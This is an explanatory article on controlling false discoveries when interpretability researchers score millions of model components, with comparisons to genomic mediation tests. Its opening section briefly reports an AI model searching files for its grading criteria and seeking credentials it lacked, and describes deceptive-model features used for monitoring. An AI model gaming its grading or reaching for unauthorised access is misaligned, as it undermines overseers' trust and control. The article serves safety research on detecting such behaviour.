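# Controlling false discoveries when searching for safety-relevant mechanisms among millions of model components

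## What is being searched for, and why does a large search produce false findings?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. Much of the work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, is a search. A researcher picks a behaviour, scores every part of the model by how much it contributes to that behaviour, and keeps the parts with the highest scores. There may be millions of parts, so some will score well by luck. Geneticists had the same problem when they began testing hundreds of thousands of places on human DNA for a role in disease, and they developed statistical methods to limit false findings.

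### Components and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token's position and updates them layer by layer. Each number in these lists is a neuron. An attention head is a larger unit that moves information between positions. Neurons, heads and the connections between them are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can score or alter one at a time.

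A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons less suitable to search, although they are easy to list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) start from one suspected reason for these mixed responses, superposition. A model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are active at once.

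A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the current token, and b is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the f's, which drives nearly all of them to zero on any one token. The directions are the SAE features, and researchers name them by looking at the text that activates them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in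 the activations, so a search over features may miss up to 35% of it.

Some of the features were for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. A safety researcher who knew which few features represent deception could monitor them while the model runs, suppress them, or check whether retraining had removed them. Anthropic already does some of this monitoring. According to the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff picked out features for concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks, then flagged training transcripts in which one of those features was unusually active. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be graded on.

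A feature's name is a poor guide to what the feature does, though. Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things. Anthropic had to discard transcripts in which the model was only reading about the relevant concept or writing fiction about it. When its researchers strengthened an "unsafe and risky code" feature in a session where the model was searching for credentials it lacked, the model searched less and refused more. Finding the features that produce a behaviour therefore requires a causal test.

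### Mediation

Mediation analysis is such a test. It estimates how much of the effect of an exposure (the cause that varies) on an outcome (the result one measures) passes through a variable in between, called the mediator.

Smoking alters DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA at places called CpG sites. Methylation can reduce the activity of nearby genes, so smoking may harm the lungs partly through methylation. *From blood to lung tissue* (de Vries, van der Plaat and colleagues, 2018) measured methylation at 420,938 CpG sites in the blood of 658 smokers. Methylation at 15 sites varied with how much the person had smoked, and a mediation analysis identified 10 of those sites as links between smoking and lung function. In a second group of people, *Epigenome-wide association study of lung function level and its change* found significant mediation at nine of the ten.

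For one site, the analysis comes down to two equations, with X for smoking, M for methylation and Y for lung function:

M = a constant + αX + noise

Y = a constant + βM + γX + noise

Alpha (α) is the exposure's effect on the mediator. Beta (β) is the mediator's effect on the outcome with the exposure held fixed, which here means comparing people who smoke the same amount. The indirect effect, α × β, is the part of the exposure's effect that passes through this mediator. The direct effect, γ, is the rest. "No mediation" at a site is a composite null hypothesis because it is true if α is zero, β is zero, or both are.

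The language-model version has the same three pieces. In an example from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the exposure is a change of prompt from "The teacher" to "The teachers", and the outcome is the model's preference for "are" over "is" as the next word, measured as the difference between their log probabilities. To get the indirect effect through one feature, the researcher

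1. runs the model on "The teachers" and records the feature's activation;
2. runs the model on "The teacher" and records its preference for "are";
3. runs "The teacher" again with the feature overwritten by the recorded value, and measures how far the preference moves.

This is called activation patching. Alpha corresponds to the change in the feature's activation between the two prompts, and beta to the shift in the answer per unit of activation. Because a network is not linear, alpha times beta only approximates the whole effect, which patching measures directly. To study deception, one would swap in a prompt that gives the model something to hide and measure whether it lies.

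*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual search as computing the indirect effect of every candidate and keeping those with the highest scores. Patching needs a separate run for each candidate, so large searches often use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

### Four assumptions about hidden causes

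In a human population nobody can overwrite a person's methylation and see what happens. The researcher has to infer the indirect effect from people as they come, and Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, list four assumptions behind that inference. All of them concern confounders, which are common causes that make two things move together. In the smoking example they are:

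1. Nothing unmeasured influences both smoking and methylation. (Age may well influence both, so the study has to measure it and adjust for it.)
2. Nothing unmeasured influences both smoking and lung function. Dusty work might.
3. Nothing unmeasured influences both methylation and lung function, as an infection could.
4. Nothing that smoking itself changes, measured or not, influences both methylation and lung function. Inflammation is an obvious suspect.

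Randomly assigning the exposure usually deals with hidden causes of the exposure, but not with hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome, because the mediator itself is not randomly assigned. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* states that the assumption of no such common causes usually fails. The equations also assume the direction of causation. *Smoking, DNA Methylation, and Lung Function*, which used inherited gene variants as a kind of natural experiment, found signs that methylation influences smoking at some sites, rather than the reverse.

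Most of this worry does not apply to language models. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, an early application of mediation to language models, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) noted that a researcher can never see the same patient both with and without a drug, but can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention. For a given pair of prompts, the patching result is a fact about the model. Chance still matters because the researcher tests a limited sample of prompts and wants to draw a conclusion about the behaviour in general.

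### What a million tests do

The p-value, the standard measure of how easily chance could explain a result, is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the component has no effect. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) computes p-values for attention heads by randomly flipping the signs of each head's measured effects many times and counting how often the average is as large as the observed one. This works because a head with no real effect should push the answer up on some prompts and down on others, about equally. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect that exists.

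Suppose a researcher tests 1,000,000 components for a role in some behaviour, and only 100 of them have one. The researcher reports every component with a p-value below 0.001. The test has 80% power, so it detects about 80 of the 100 real components. Each of the other 999,900 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, so about 1,000 of them also pass. The final list has about 1,080 components, about 93% of them false positives.

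No single test has misbehaved here. The figure of 0.001 is the chance that a useless component passes. What the reader of the list wants to know is the chance that a component which passed is useless, and that depends heavily on how many real ones there were to find. If r is the fraction of components that are real and t is the p-value threshold, the expected false share is roughly

(1 − r) × t / [(1 − r) × t + r × power]

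With a million components, the same threshold and the same power, it runs like this:

| Real components | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 990 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 56% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 93% |
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 99% |

The number of false findings barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the components are useless in every case. The number of true findings falls, so the false ones come to far outnumber them.

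Interpretability searches probably belong towards the bottom of the table. When Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, altering 10 heads matched the effect of altering all of them. Marks and colleagues accounted for most of a small model's performance at matching verbs to subjects with fewer than 100 nodes, mostly SAE features, although each of their SAEs had tens of thousands of features. Deception is much more complex than verb agreement, and nobody knows how many components it involves, but even several thousand would be a tiny fraction of 34 million.

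### Two corrections

The false discovery proportion is the share of false findings in one study's list, 93% in the example above. A researcher cannot observe it without knowing which findings are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value, the average over many repetitions of the study, counting an empty list as zero. A single study can therefore have more than 5% false findings even when the FDR is held to 5%. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of reporting even one false finding, so controlling it is stricter. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, shows how fast the FWER grows with the number of tests. With m independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and nothing real to find, it is 1 − 0.95^m, which is over 64% at twenty tests and over 99% at a hundred.

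The Bonferroni correction controls the FWER:

1. Choose the acceptable probability of any false finding, say 0.05.
2. Divide it by the number of tests.
3. Report only the results whose p-value is at or below that quotient.

The Bonferroni correction works because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the tests are correlated. De Vries and colleagues applied it to their CpG sites, which gave a threshold of 0.05 / 420,938, or about 0.00000012. In the safety literature, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a LessWrong post, compared a deliberately deceptive model's answers when it concealed something and when it confessed, and 43 features passed the correction. Comparison with the base model showed that some of these features reflected language patterns that predated the deceptive training. The correction didn't rule them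 out because it guards only against chance differences, and these differences weren't due to chance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR instead:

1. Choose a target rate q, say 0.05.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value at rank k its own limit, (k / m) × q.
4. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
5. Report that result and every result ranked above it.

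Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.033, 0.039 and 0.30. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares them, in order, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value exceeds its limit, but the fourth is within its limit, so the procedure reports the first four. Bonferroni, with a single threshold of 0.01, reports one. The limits loosen as the list grows because a longer list can contain more errors at the same percentage. Unlike Bonferroni's, the procedure's guarantee doesn't hold under every kind of correlation between tests; the original proof assumes that they are independent.

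Applied to the million components, both corrections remove nearly all the false findings but also miss most of the real components. The figures here assume independent tests, normally distributed scores and real effects of equal size. Bonferroni sets the threshold at 0.00000005, which lowers power from 80% to about 9%, so it finds about nine of the hundred real components and almost certainly no false ones. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% finds about 24 components, of which about one is false. Restoring Bonferroni's power to 80% would take about 2.3 times as many prompts.

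## How do attribution patching and sparse feature circuits choose components?

Attribution patching and the sparse feature circuit method estimate each component's indirect effect on a sample of prompts, average the estimates, and keep the components with a large average. They don't compute a p-value for each component, which both corrections require. The quality of the list depends on how accurate the estimates are and where the researcher sets the cutoff.

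### The cost of exact measurement

Write m for the outcome, a for a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ for its activation on the altered one. Activation patching then measures

effect = m(with a′ in place of a) − m(with a)

Each measurement takes one forward pass, or one run of the model from prompt to output, because the model has to recompute everything downstream of the component.

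This takes very little compute for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. There are far more neurons, partly because researchers usually count each neuron once per token position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion for Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt. At a thousand passes a second, testing them all on a single pair of prompts would take a month, and researchers want an average over many pairs.

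### A straight-line estimate

Attribution patching replaces the measurement with a calculation. Treat m as a function of one activation, and write δ for the change a′ − a. A Taylor expansion gives

m(a + δ) − m(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which m changes as a changes, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so a component's score is the change in its activation times the gradient of the outcome. These two factors roughly correspond to alpha and beta.

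This method saves computation because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, produces the gradient g for every activation in one backward pass. Two forward passes supply a and a′ for every component, so three passes are enough to score all 2.7 billion candidates.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the formula to edges, the connections that carry one component's output into a later component's input. The method averages each edge's absolute score over the prompt pairs and keeps the k edges with the highest averages as the circuit. On three tasks whose circuits other researchers had worked out by hand, it recovered those circuits better overall than ACDC, an earlier algorithm that tests edges by activation patching.

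The scores were poor estimates of the exact effects, though. On one task, completing the documentation of a Python function, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. Syed and colleagues also pointed out that circuits found by hand are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy test.

The method fails completely for some outcomes. Suppose m is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unaltered model. Before any change, m is zero, which is its minimum. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every edge scores zero.

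### Where the straight line fails

Suppose a component affects the outcome only through the sigmoid function, m = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Attention heads contain a function of this shape.

Suppose the activation is 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching moves m from 0.998 to 0.5, an effect of −0.498. But the slope at 6 is 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.0025 × (−6) = −0.015. That is more than thirty times too small, and the component would probably be left off the list.

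If we swap the two prompts, the slope is measured at 0, where it is 0.25, and the estimate becomes 0.25 × 6 = +1.5. This is three times the true effect and more than m can change, even though the estimate for the same component was negligible in the original direction.

Integrated gradients, a variant that takes more compute, uses the average slope along the path from a to a′. With ten evenly spaced points, the first at the altered value, it gives −0.57 and +0.42 in the two directions. Both estimates are inexact but close enough to rank the component roughly correctly. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to the edge method to make its circuits more faithful.

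Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of missed components, cancellation and saturation of this kind. In cancellation, a component may raise m by 10 through its direct connection to the output and lower it by 9.5 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.5. If the linear estimate overestimates the size of the decrease by 5%, the estimated net effect is only 0.025, and the component may be missed.

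Their improved method, AtP*, addresses both problems. For saturated attention, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from that point on. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. The researcher then patches the highest-scoring components exactly. To check for missed components, AtP* also patches random subsets of the remaining ones and computes an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among them. It provides no comparable statistical guarantee for the components the search kept.

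### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the curvature of the whole downstream network. Earlier fixes concentrate on the curvature of the nonlinear function next to the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the downstream network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone made them less accurate, with errors above 750%.

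They fix this by restoring the second term of the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. One extra backward pass gives the product Hδ, so they don't have to compute all of H, which would be infeasible. The corrected method takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching. For large changes in activation, they split the path into several steps and correct each one.

For the sigmoid starting from 6, a single correction improves the estimate only from −0.015 to −0.059, because the gradient and the curvature are both small there. Taking five corrected steps gives −0.49, which is almost exactly right.

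Zhang and Wang measured the error as a percentage of the range of true effects for the five attention heads with the largest true effects. In the indirect-object task, the model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the factual task, it completes a statement of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
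|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The single correction greatly reduces the error on indirect objects, except in Pythia-410M, where it overshoots and more than doubles the error. On facts it barely helps, leaving an error of half the range, which is hard to accept. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M's attention heads, the typical error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for Zhang and Wang's own reimplementation of AtP* and 1.0% for the single correction.

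Errors of this size change which components a researcher reports. One attention head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest true effect of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, so a list of the top 20 would have left it out. The correction moved it to 12th.

To save time, Zhang and Wang correct only the components with a high reliability score, which is the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but most of the components it flagged didn't need correcting. The score also misses the threefold overestimate in the sigmoid example, because the curvature at 0 is zero, which makes the score zero.

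Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that attribution patching also tends to misjudge a given component in the same direction on many prompts of the same task. Averaging over more prompts reduces random error but not this bias.

Zhang and colleagues used this pattern to correct the estimates. They measured some effects exactly, then adjusted the other estimates by the errors they found. On single prompts, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the error by 11% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact checks of the top scorers. For effects averaged over many prompts, it reduced the error on factual completion by 75% to 79% compared with uncorrected estimates, but increased the error by 52% on one model's indirect-object task. The correction also didn't clearly help identify the largest effects.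 On single prompts of Gemma-2-9B, both correction and exact checks found nearly all of the ten largest, and for averaged effects the researchers could not establish that correction helped find them.

These figures come from attention heads and neurons. The linear estimate may be much better for SAE features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, and the estimates from plain attribution patching had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact effects. However, they tested one task on one small model, and the largest effects dominate a correlation, so the estimates could still put features near a cutoff on the wrong side of it.

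### Sparse feature circuits

In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits by combining these estimates with SAEs. They trained SAEs on the outputs of every layer's parts in Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

1. Rewrite each list of activations as the SAE's weighted sum of features plus an error term, which holds whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In these SAEs the error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Including it makes the sum exact, so the model behaves as before.
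2. Treat every feature and every error term, at every token position, as a node. Estimate its indirect effect on each pair of prompts. Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate except in the earliest layers, where it gave estimates that were too small, and so used integrated gradients with ten points.
3. Average over prompts. If the prompts share a template, so that the subject is always the second word, average separately at each position. Otherwise, add up each feature's effects over all positions first.
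4. Keep every node whose average effect, ignoring its sign, exceeds a node threshold, typically 0.1.
5. Score the edges between the nodes. An edge's score is the change in the upstream node, times the gradient of the downstream node with respect to the upstream one, times the gradient of m with respect to the downstream node. Where part of that influence passes through a third node, subtract that part. Keep edges above a second threshold, typically 0.01.
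6. Label the surviving features by reading the text that activates them.

One of the resulting graphs has 86 nodes and covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others mark the clause "that the managers like", and the model uses them to carry the subject's number to the end of that clause.

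To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and compute

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node averaged out. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. They used prompts that had played no part in finding the circuit, and left the first two layers intact because nodes there respond to particular words. By this measure it took about 1,500 neurons to recover even half of the performance, against fewer than 100 nodes for most of it. The 86-node circuit scored just 0.21. Removing the error terms of the main layer-to-layer channel severely disrupted the model, so a good part of the mechanism lay in nodes that nobody can label.

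Faithfulness is a good test for missing components but a weak test for falsely included ones, because adding a useless node to a circuit doesn't change the score. The entire model, treated as a circuit, scores exactly 1.

The editing experiment is better evidence that the method finds something real. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier could learn gender instead of profession, and largely did. The researchers read through the 67 features in its circuit, judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession, and switched those off. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

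| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last column shows accuracy for whichever of the four groups, such as male nurses, the classifier got wrong most often. The edit nearly matched training on balanced data without using any. Switching off 55 neurons that the researchers chose using the balanced data raised profession accuracy only to 75.5%. However, the experiment tests the 55 features only as a group. Switching off a feature that does nothing doesn't change accuracy, so a fair number of the 55 could be false positives.

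### Larger models

Marks and colleagues also computed sparse feature circuits without human-chosen tasks. They grouped passages of text by the model's internal state and computed circuits for thousands of the groups, but left evaluating those circuits as an open problem.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, moved to Gemma-1 2B, which has about thirty times as many parameters. They studied how the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small". The original method didn't work on this model until they pooled each feature's effects over tokens with the same role, such as all the arrows, and scored the model's predictions on every example after the first. Scoring only the last example had favoured features that copy text from earlier in the prompt.

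Researchers also replaced some of the SAEs with transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation by predicting the output of a layer of neurons from its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each on Qwen-3 models. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of all later layers. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it keeps an error node for each layer and token position, much like the error terms used in 2024.

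Attribution graphs, which researchers draw using transcoders, are the successors of sparse feature circuits and use much the same selection rule. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma-3-4b, scores each edge by multiplying the source feature's activation by a local derivative, and deletes edges that score below a cutoff.

### What a cutoff controls

A rule that keeps the top k edges returns k edges even if none of them matters. A fixed threshold can return an empty list, but its value isn't tied to an error rate. Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for the "athlete" sentences so that there would be a manageable number of nodes to label, 0.2 for simpler sentences, and 0.4 for number sequences.

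How many useless components pass a given threshold depends on the number of prompts. Imagine a million components whose effect is zero on average but varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. With exact measurements and normally distributed averages, a threshold of 0.1 lets through:

| Prompt pairs | Standard error of the average | Useless components kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | about 317,000 |
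| 100 | 0.05 | about 45,500 |
| 400 | 0.025 | about 63 |

A real search over SAE features would do better than this, because a feature that is inactive on both prompts scores exactly zero. But readers can't tell from a reported threshold of 0.1 which row applies, and the false share also depends on the number of real components. Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues average absolute scores, which prevents opposite effects from cancelling. But then more prompts don't help, because each of the million components would average about 0.4 on any number of prompts.

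Kramár and colleagues regard false positives as a small problem because exact patching of the short list exposes them. Exact patching does catch errors of approximation. But if the researcher patches on the same prompts, a component that scored high because of the choice of prompts will score high again, so the check needs new prompts.

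## How do genomic studies test hundreds of thousands of mediators one at a time?

Genomic studies compute a p-value for every candidate, unlike attribution patching and sparse feature circuits. For each CpG site, the researcher estimates alpha and beta in two small regressions, gets a p-value for each, and combines the two into one p-value for mediation. Combining them is hard because the two traditional tests are far too conservative when most sites have nothing to do with either the exposure or the outcome, and some of their replacements produce many times more false findings than they should.

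### Three kinds of non-mediator

At each site, the researcher fits the two equations from the smoking example, adding measured confounders such as age and sex. Dividing each estimated coefficient by its standard error gives a z-score, Z_α or Z_β, which follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) if the true coefficient is zero. Each z-score gives a p-value, p_α or p_β. The errors in the two estimates are independent, and all the methods below rely on this.

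The composite null hypothesis, αβ = 0, is true if only α is zero, only β is zero (both partial nulls), or both are zero (a double null). The great majority of sites are double nulls. A test has to work in all three cases because the researcher doesn't know which one applies to a given site.

Testing mediators separately keeps the computation small, but it treats them as unrelated, and none of these tests is reliable when the mediators are strongly correlated.

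### Why the traditional tests miss so much

The Sobel test, from 1982, divides the estimated product of alpha and beta by its approximate standard error. In terms of the z-scores, this is

T = Z_α Z_β / √(Z_α² + Z_β²)

The test compares T with a standard normal distribution, which is correct for a partial null. If alpha is zero and beta is large, for instance, Z_α is standard normal and Z_β is much larger in magnitude, so T almost equals Z_α, apart from its sign.

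If both effects are zero, treat the two z-scores as the coordinates of a point at distance R from the origin and angle θ, so that Z_α = R cos θ and Z_β = R sin θ. Then

T = R cos θ sin θ = ½ R sin 2θ

Every angle is equally likely, so sin 2θ has the same distribution as sin θ, and R sin 2θ has the same distribution as Z_β. T is therefore half of a standard normal variable, so its standard deviation is 1/2. The Sobel test rejects the null at the 5% level when T is beyond ±1.96, which is almost four standard deviations from zero. This happens about once in 11,000 tries instead of once in 20.

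With n people in the study, the error in the estimated product of the two effects normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When both effects are zero, the estimate is the product of two small errors, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n (Leibovici and Goldberg, 2021, *Improving Efficiency of Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses*).

The joint significance test, or MaxP, takes the larger of p_α and p_β as the p-value for mediation. Under a partial null, the real effect has a p-value near zero if the study is big enough, so the larger p-value belongs to the zero effect and falls below a threshold t with probability t, as it should. If both effects are zero, both p-values have to fall below t by chance, which happens with probability t². At a threshold of 0.001, MaxP passes about one in a million such sites.

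The test produces so few false positives because it is stricter than it needs to be, which also makes real mediators harder to detect. Leibovici and Goldberg note that a researcher who knew that every non-mediator had two zero effects could raise the threshold from t to √t. With 100,000 sites and a Bonferroni correction, the threshold would rise from 0.0000005 to 0.0007.

### Estimating the shares of the three cases

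Nobody has that knowledge, but a study with 100,000 sites has enough data to estimate how common each case is. Let π₀₀ be the share of sites where both effects are zero, π₀₁ the share where only alpha is zero, and π₁₀ the share where only beta is zero. *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods that use these estimates.

HDMT (high-dimensional mediation testing) keeps MaxP's statistic, p_max, and corrects its distribution. A partial null falls below t with probability t and a double null with probability t², so HDMT weights the two by their shares:

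p_HDMT = (π₀₁ + π₁₀) p_max + π₀₀ p_max²

To estimate the shares, HDMT counts large p-values, which come almost entirely from effects that are zero. Suppose that of 100,000 sites, 48,500 have p_α above 0.5, 49,000 have p_β above 0.5, and 23,750 have both above 0.5. Half of zero effects should give a p-value above 0.5, so alpha is zero at about 97% of sites and beta at about 98%. Where both are zero, a quarter of sites should have both p-values above 0.5, so π₀₀ is about 95%. Subtracting π₀₀ from 97% and 98% gives π₀₁ = 2% and π₁₀ = 3%. Even if the sites are independent, chance alone moves these two estimates by about half a percentage point.

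HDMT also adjusts for small studies, where a real but weak effect may not give a tiny p-value. A partial null then passes less often than the formula assumes, so HDMT estimates how often the real effect would pass and multiplies the formula's pass rate by that estimate.

DACT (the divide-aggregate composite-null test) starts from the p-value that would be right in each case. If only alpha is zero, that is p_α. If only beta is zero, it is p_β, and if both are zero, it is p_max². DACT averages the three, weighted by shares that it estimates from a Fourier analysis of the z-scores:

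DACT = π₀₁ p_α + π₁₀ p_β + π₀₀ p_max²

For example, a site in a study with the shares just estimated might have p_α = 0.001 and p_β = 0.0004, which correspond to z-scores of about 3.29 and 3.54.

| Test | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel | T = 2.41 | 0.016 |
| MaxP | the larger of 0.001 and 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| HDMT | 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.001² | 0.00005 |
| DACT, before calibration | 0.02 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.0004 + 0.95 × 0.001² | 0.00003 |

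The same data give p-values that differ by a factor of about 500. The two smaller ones need careful reading.

HDMT's p-value is an average over all the non-mediators in the study, so it can be wrong for a particular site. If the researcher knows from earlier work that smoking changes methylation at that site, only beta is in doubt, and the right p-value is p_β = 0.0004, eight times HDMT's.

DACT's score is even lower, but partly because it is an average of p-values, which is not a p-value. If real effects nearly always give tiny p-values, a randomly chosen non-mediator scores this low with a probability of about 0.00006, roughly twice the score. When none of the three shares is close to 1, DACT recalibrates its scores by converting them to a normal scale and fitting a normal curve. According to Du and colleagues, nobody has worked out the score's exact distribution, so it is unclear how accurate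 the fit is.

JT-comp, another method in the comparison, does not estimate the shares. It uses the product Z_α Z_β and assumes that the real effects are mostly small and scatter symmetrically around zero. One strong effect can produce a false positive. A site with a Z_β of 20 and a Z_α of 0.6 has a larger product than the example site, yet there is no sign that the exposure changes the site.

Du and colleagues' own method, Sobel-comp, applies HDMT's weighting to Sobel's statistic. It works best when partial nulls are very rare. When 5% of sites are partial nulls, it gives the example site a p-value of about 0.0008.

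### False positives at very small thresholds

Du and colleagues simulated 100,000 potential mediators, none of which was a true mediator, and repeated this 2,000 times. In the sparse version, 99.8% of the potential mediators had two zero effects and the rest were partial nulls. In the dense version, each of the three cases made up about a third. The table gives the false positive rate for studies of 200 people with weak effects, as a multiple of the intended rate, so a perfectly calibrated test would score 1.

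| Method | Sparse, threshold 0.001 | Sparse, threshold 0.0000005 | Dense, threshold 0.0000005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MaxP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| JT-comp | 1.1 | 15.4 | 55.0 |
| HDMT | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Sobel-comp | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| DACT | 1.5 | 21.9 | 196.5 |

The threshold that matters for 100,000 tests is the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000005, which should let through 0.05 false findings per study. At that threshold, DACT let through about 1.1 in the sparse version and nearly 10 in the dense one. All four of the newer methods appear accurate or nearly so at the looser threshold of 0.001.

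Larger samples and stronger effects made some of these problems worse. With 1,000 people and the strongest effects, JT-comp's rate of false findings in the sparse version was about 1,200 times the intended rate, or 60 false findings per study. DACT's software stopped working in many of these settings. HDMT's rate never exceeded about three times the intended rate, and in the dense version it stayed close to the intended rate with larger samples.

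Du and colleagues also simulated data with true mediators and gave each method the cutoff that held its true FDR at 5%, which is possible only in a simulation, where the mediators are known. With those cutoffs, MaxP and HDMT found the same share of the mediators. HDMT's p-value rises whenever p_max does, so the two methods rank the sites in the same order, and a researcher who kept the top 100 sites would get the same 100 from either. HDMT's advantage is that it sets a better cutoff.

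### Education and blood sugar

The same six methods gave different results on real data from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), an American cohort study. The exposure was lacking a four-year college degree, and the outcome was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over three months. Du and colleagues had data on 963 people and 402,339 CpG sites. They removed sites until no two on the same chromosome had a correlation above 0.3, which left 228,088 sites and gave a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00000022.

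JT-comp and HDMT each found two sites, and DACT found four. Sobel-comp found none, probably because the estimated share of double nulls, 87%, was too far from 100%. Sobel and MaxP gave p-values that were consistently too large. HDMT's formula implies that p_max was at least 0.0000003 at one of its two sites and at least 0.0000007 at the other, so MaxP would have missed both.

JT-comp, HDMT and DACT identified two sites in common, one in the gene SOCS3 and one in RIN3. Each site accounted for 17% or 18% of the effect of education on blood sugar. SOCS3 is a plausible mediator because other studies have linked its activity to insulin resistance.

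These results call for caution, though. The study measured methylation and blood sugar at the same examination, so blood sugar could have influenced methylation. Du and colleagues also kept only the site with the smallest MaxP p-value from each group of correlated sites. Selecting sites this way before testing makes the p-values that are left too small. The estimated shares look doubtful too. They add up to 95.6%, and if the remaining 4.4% were real mediators, there would be about 10,000 of them.

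### A test that needs no shares

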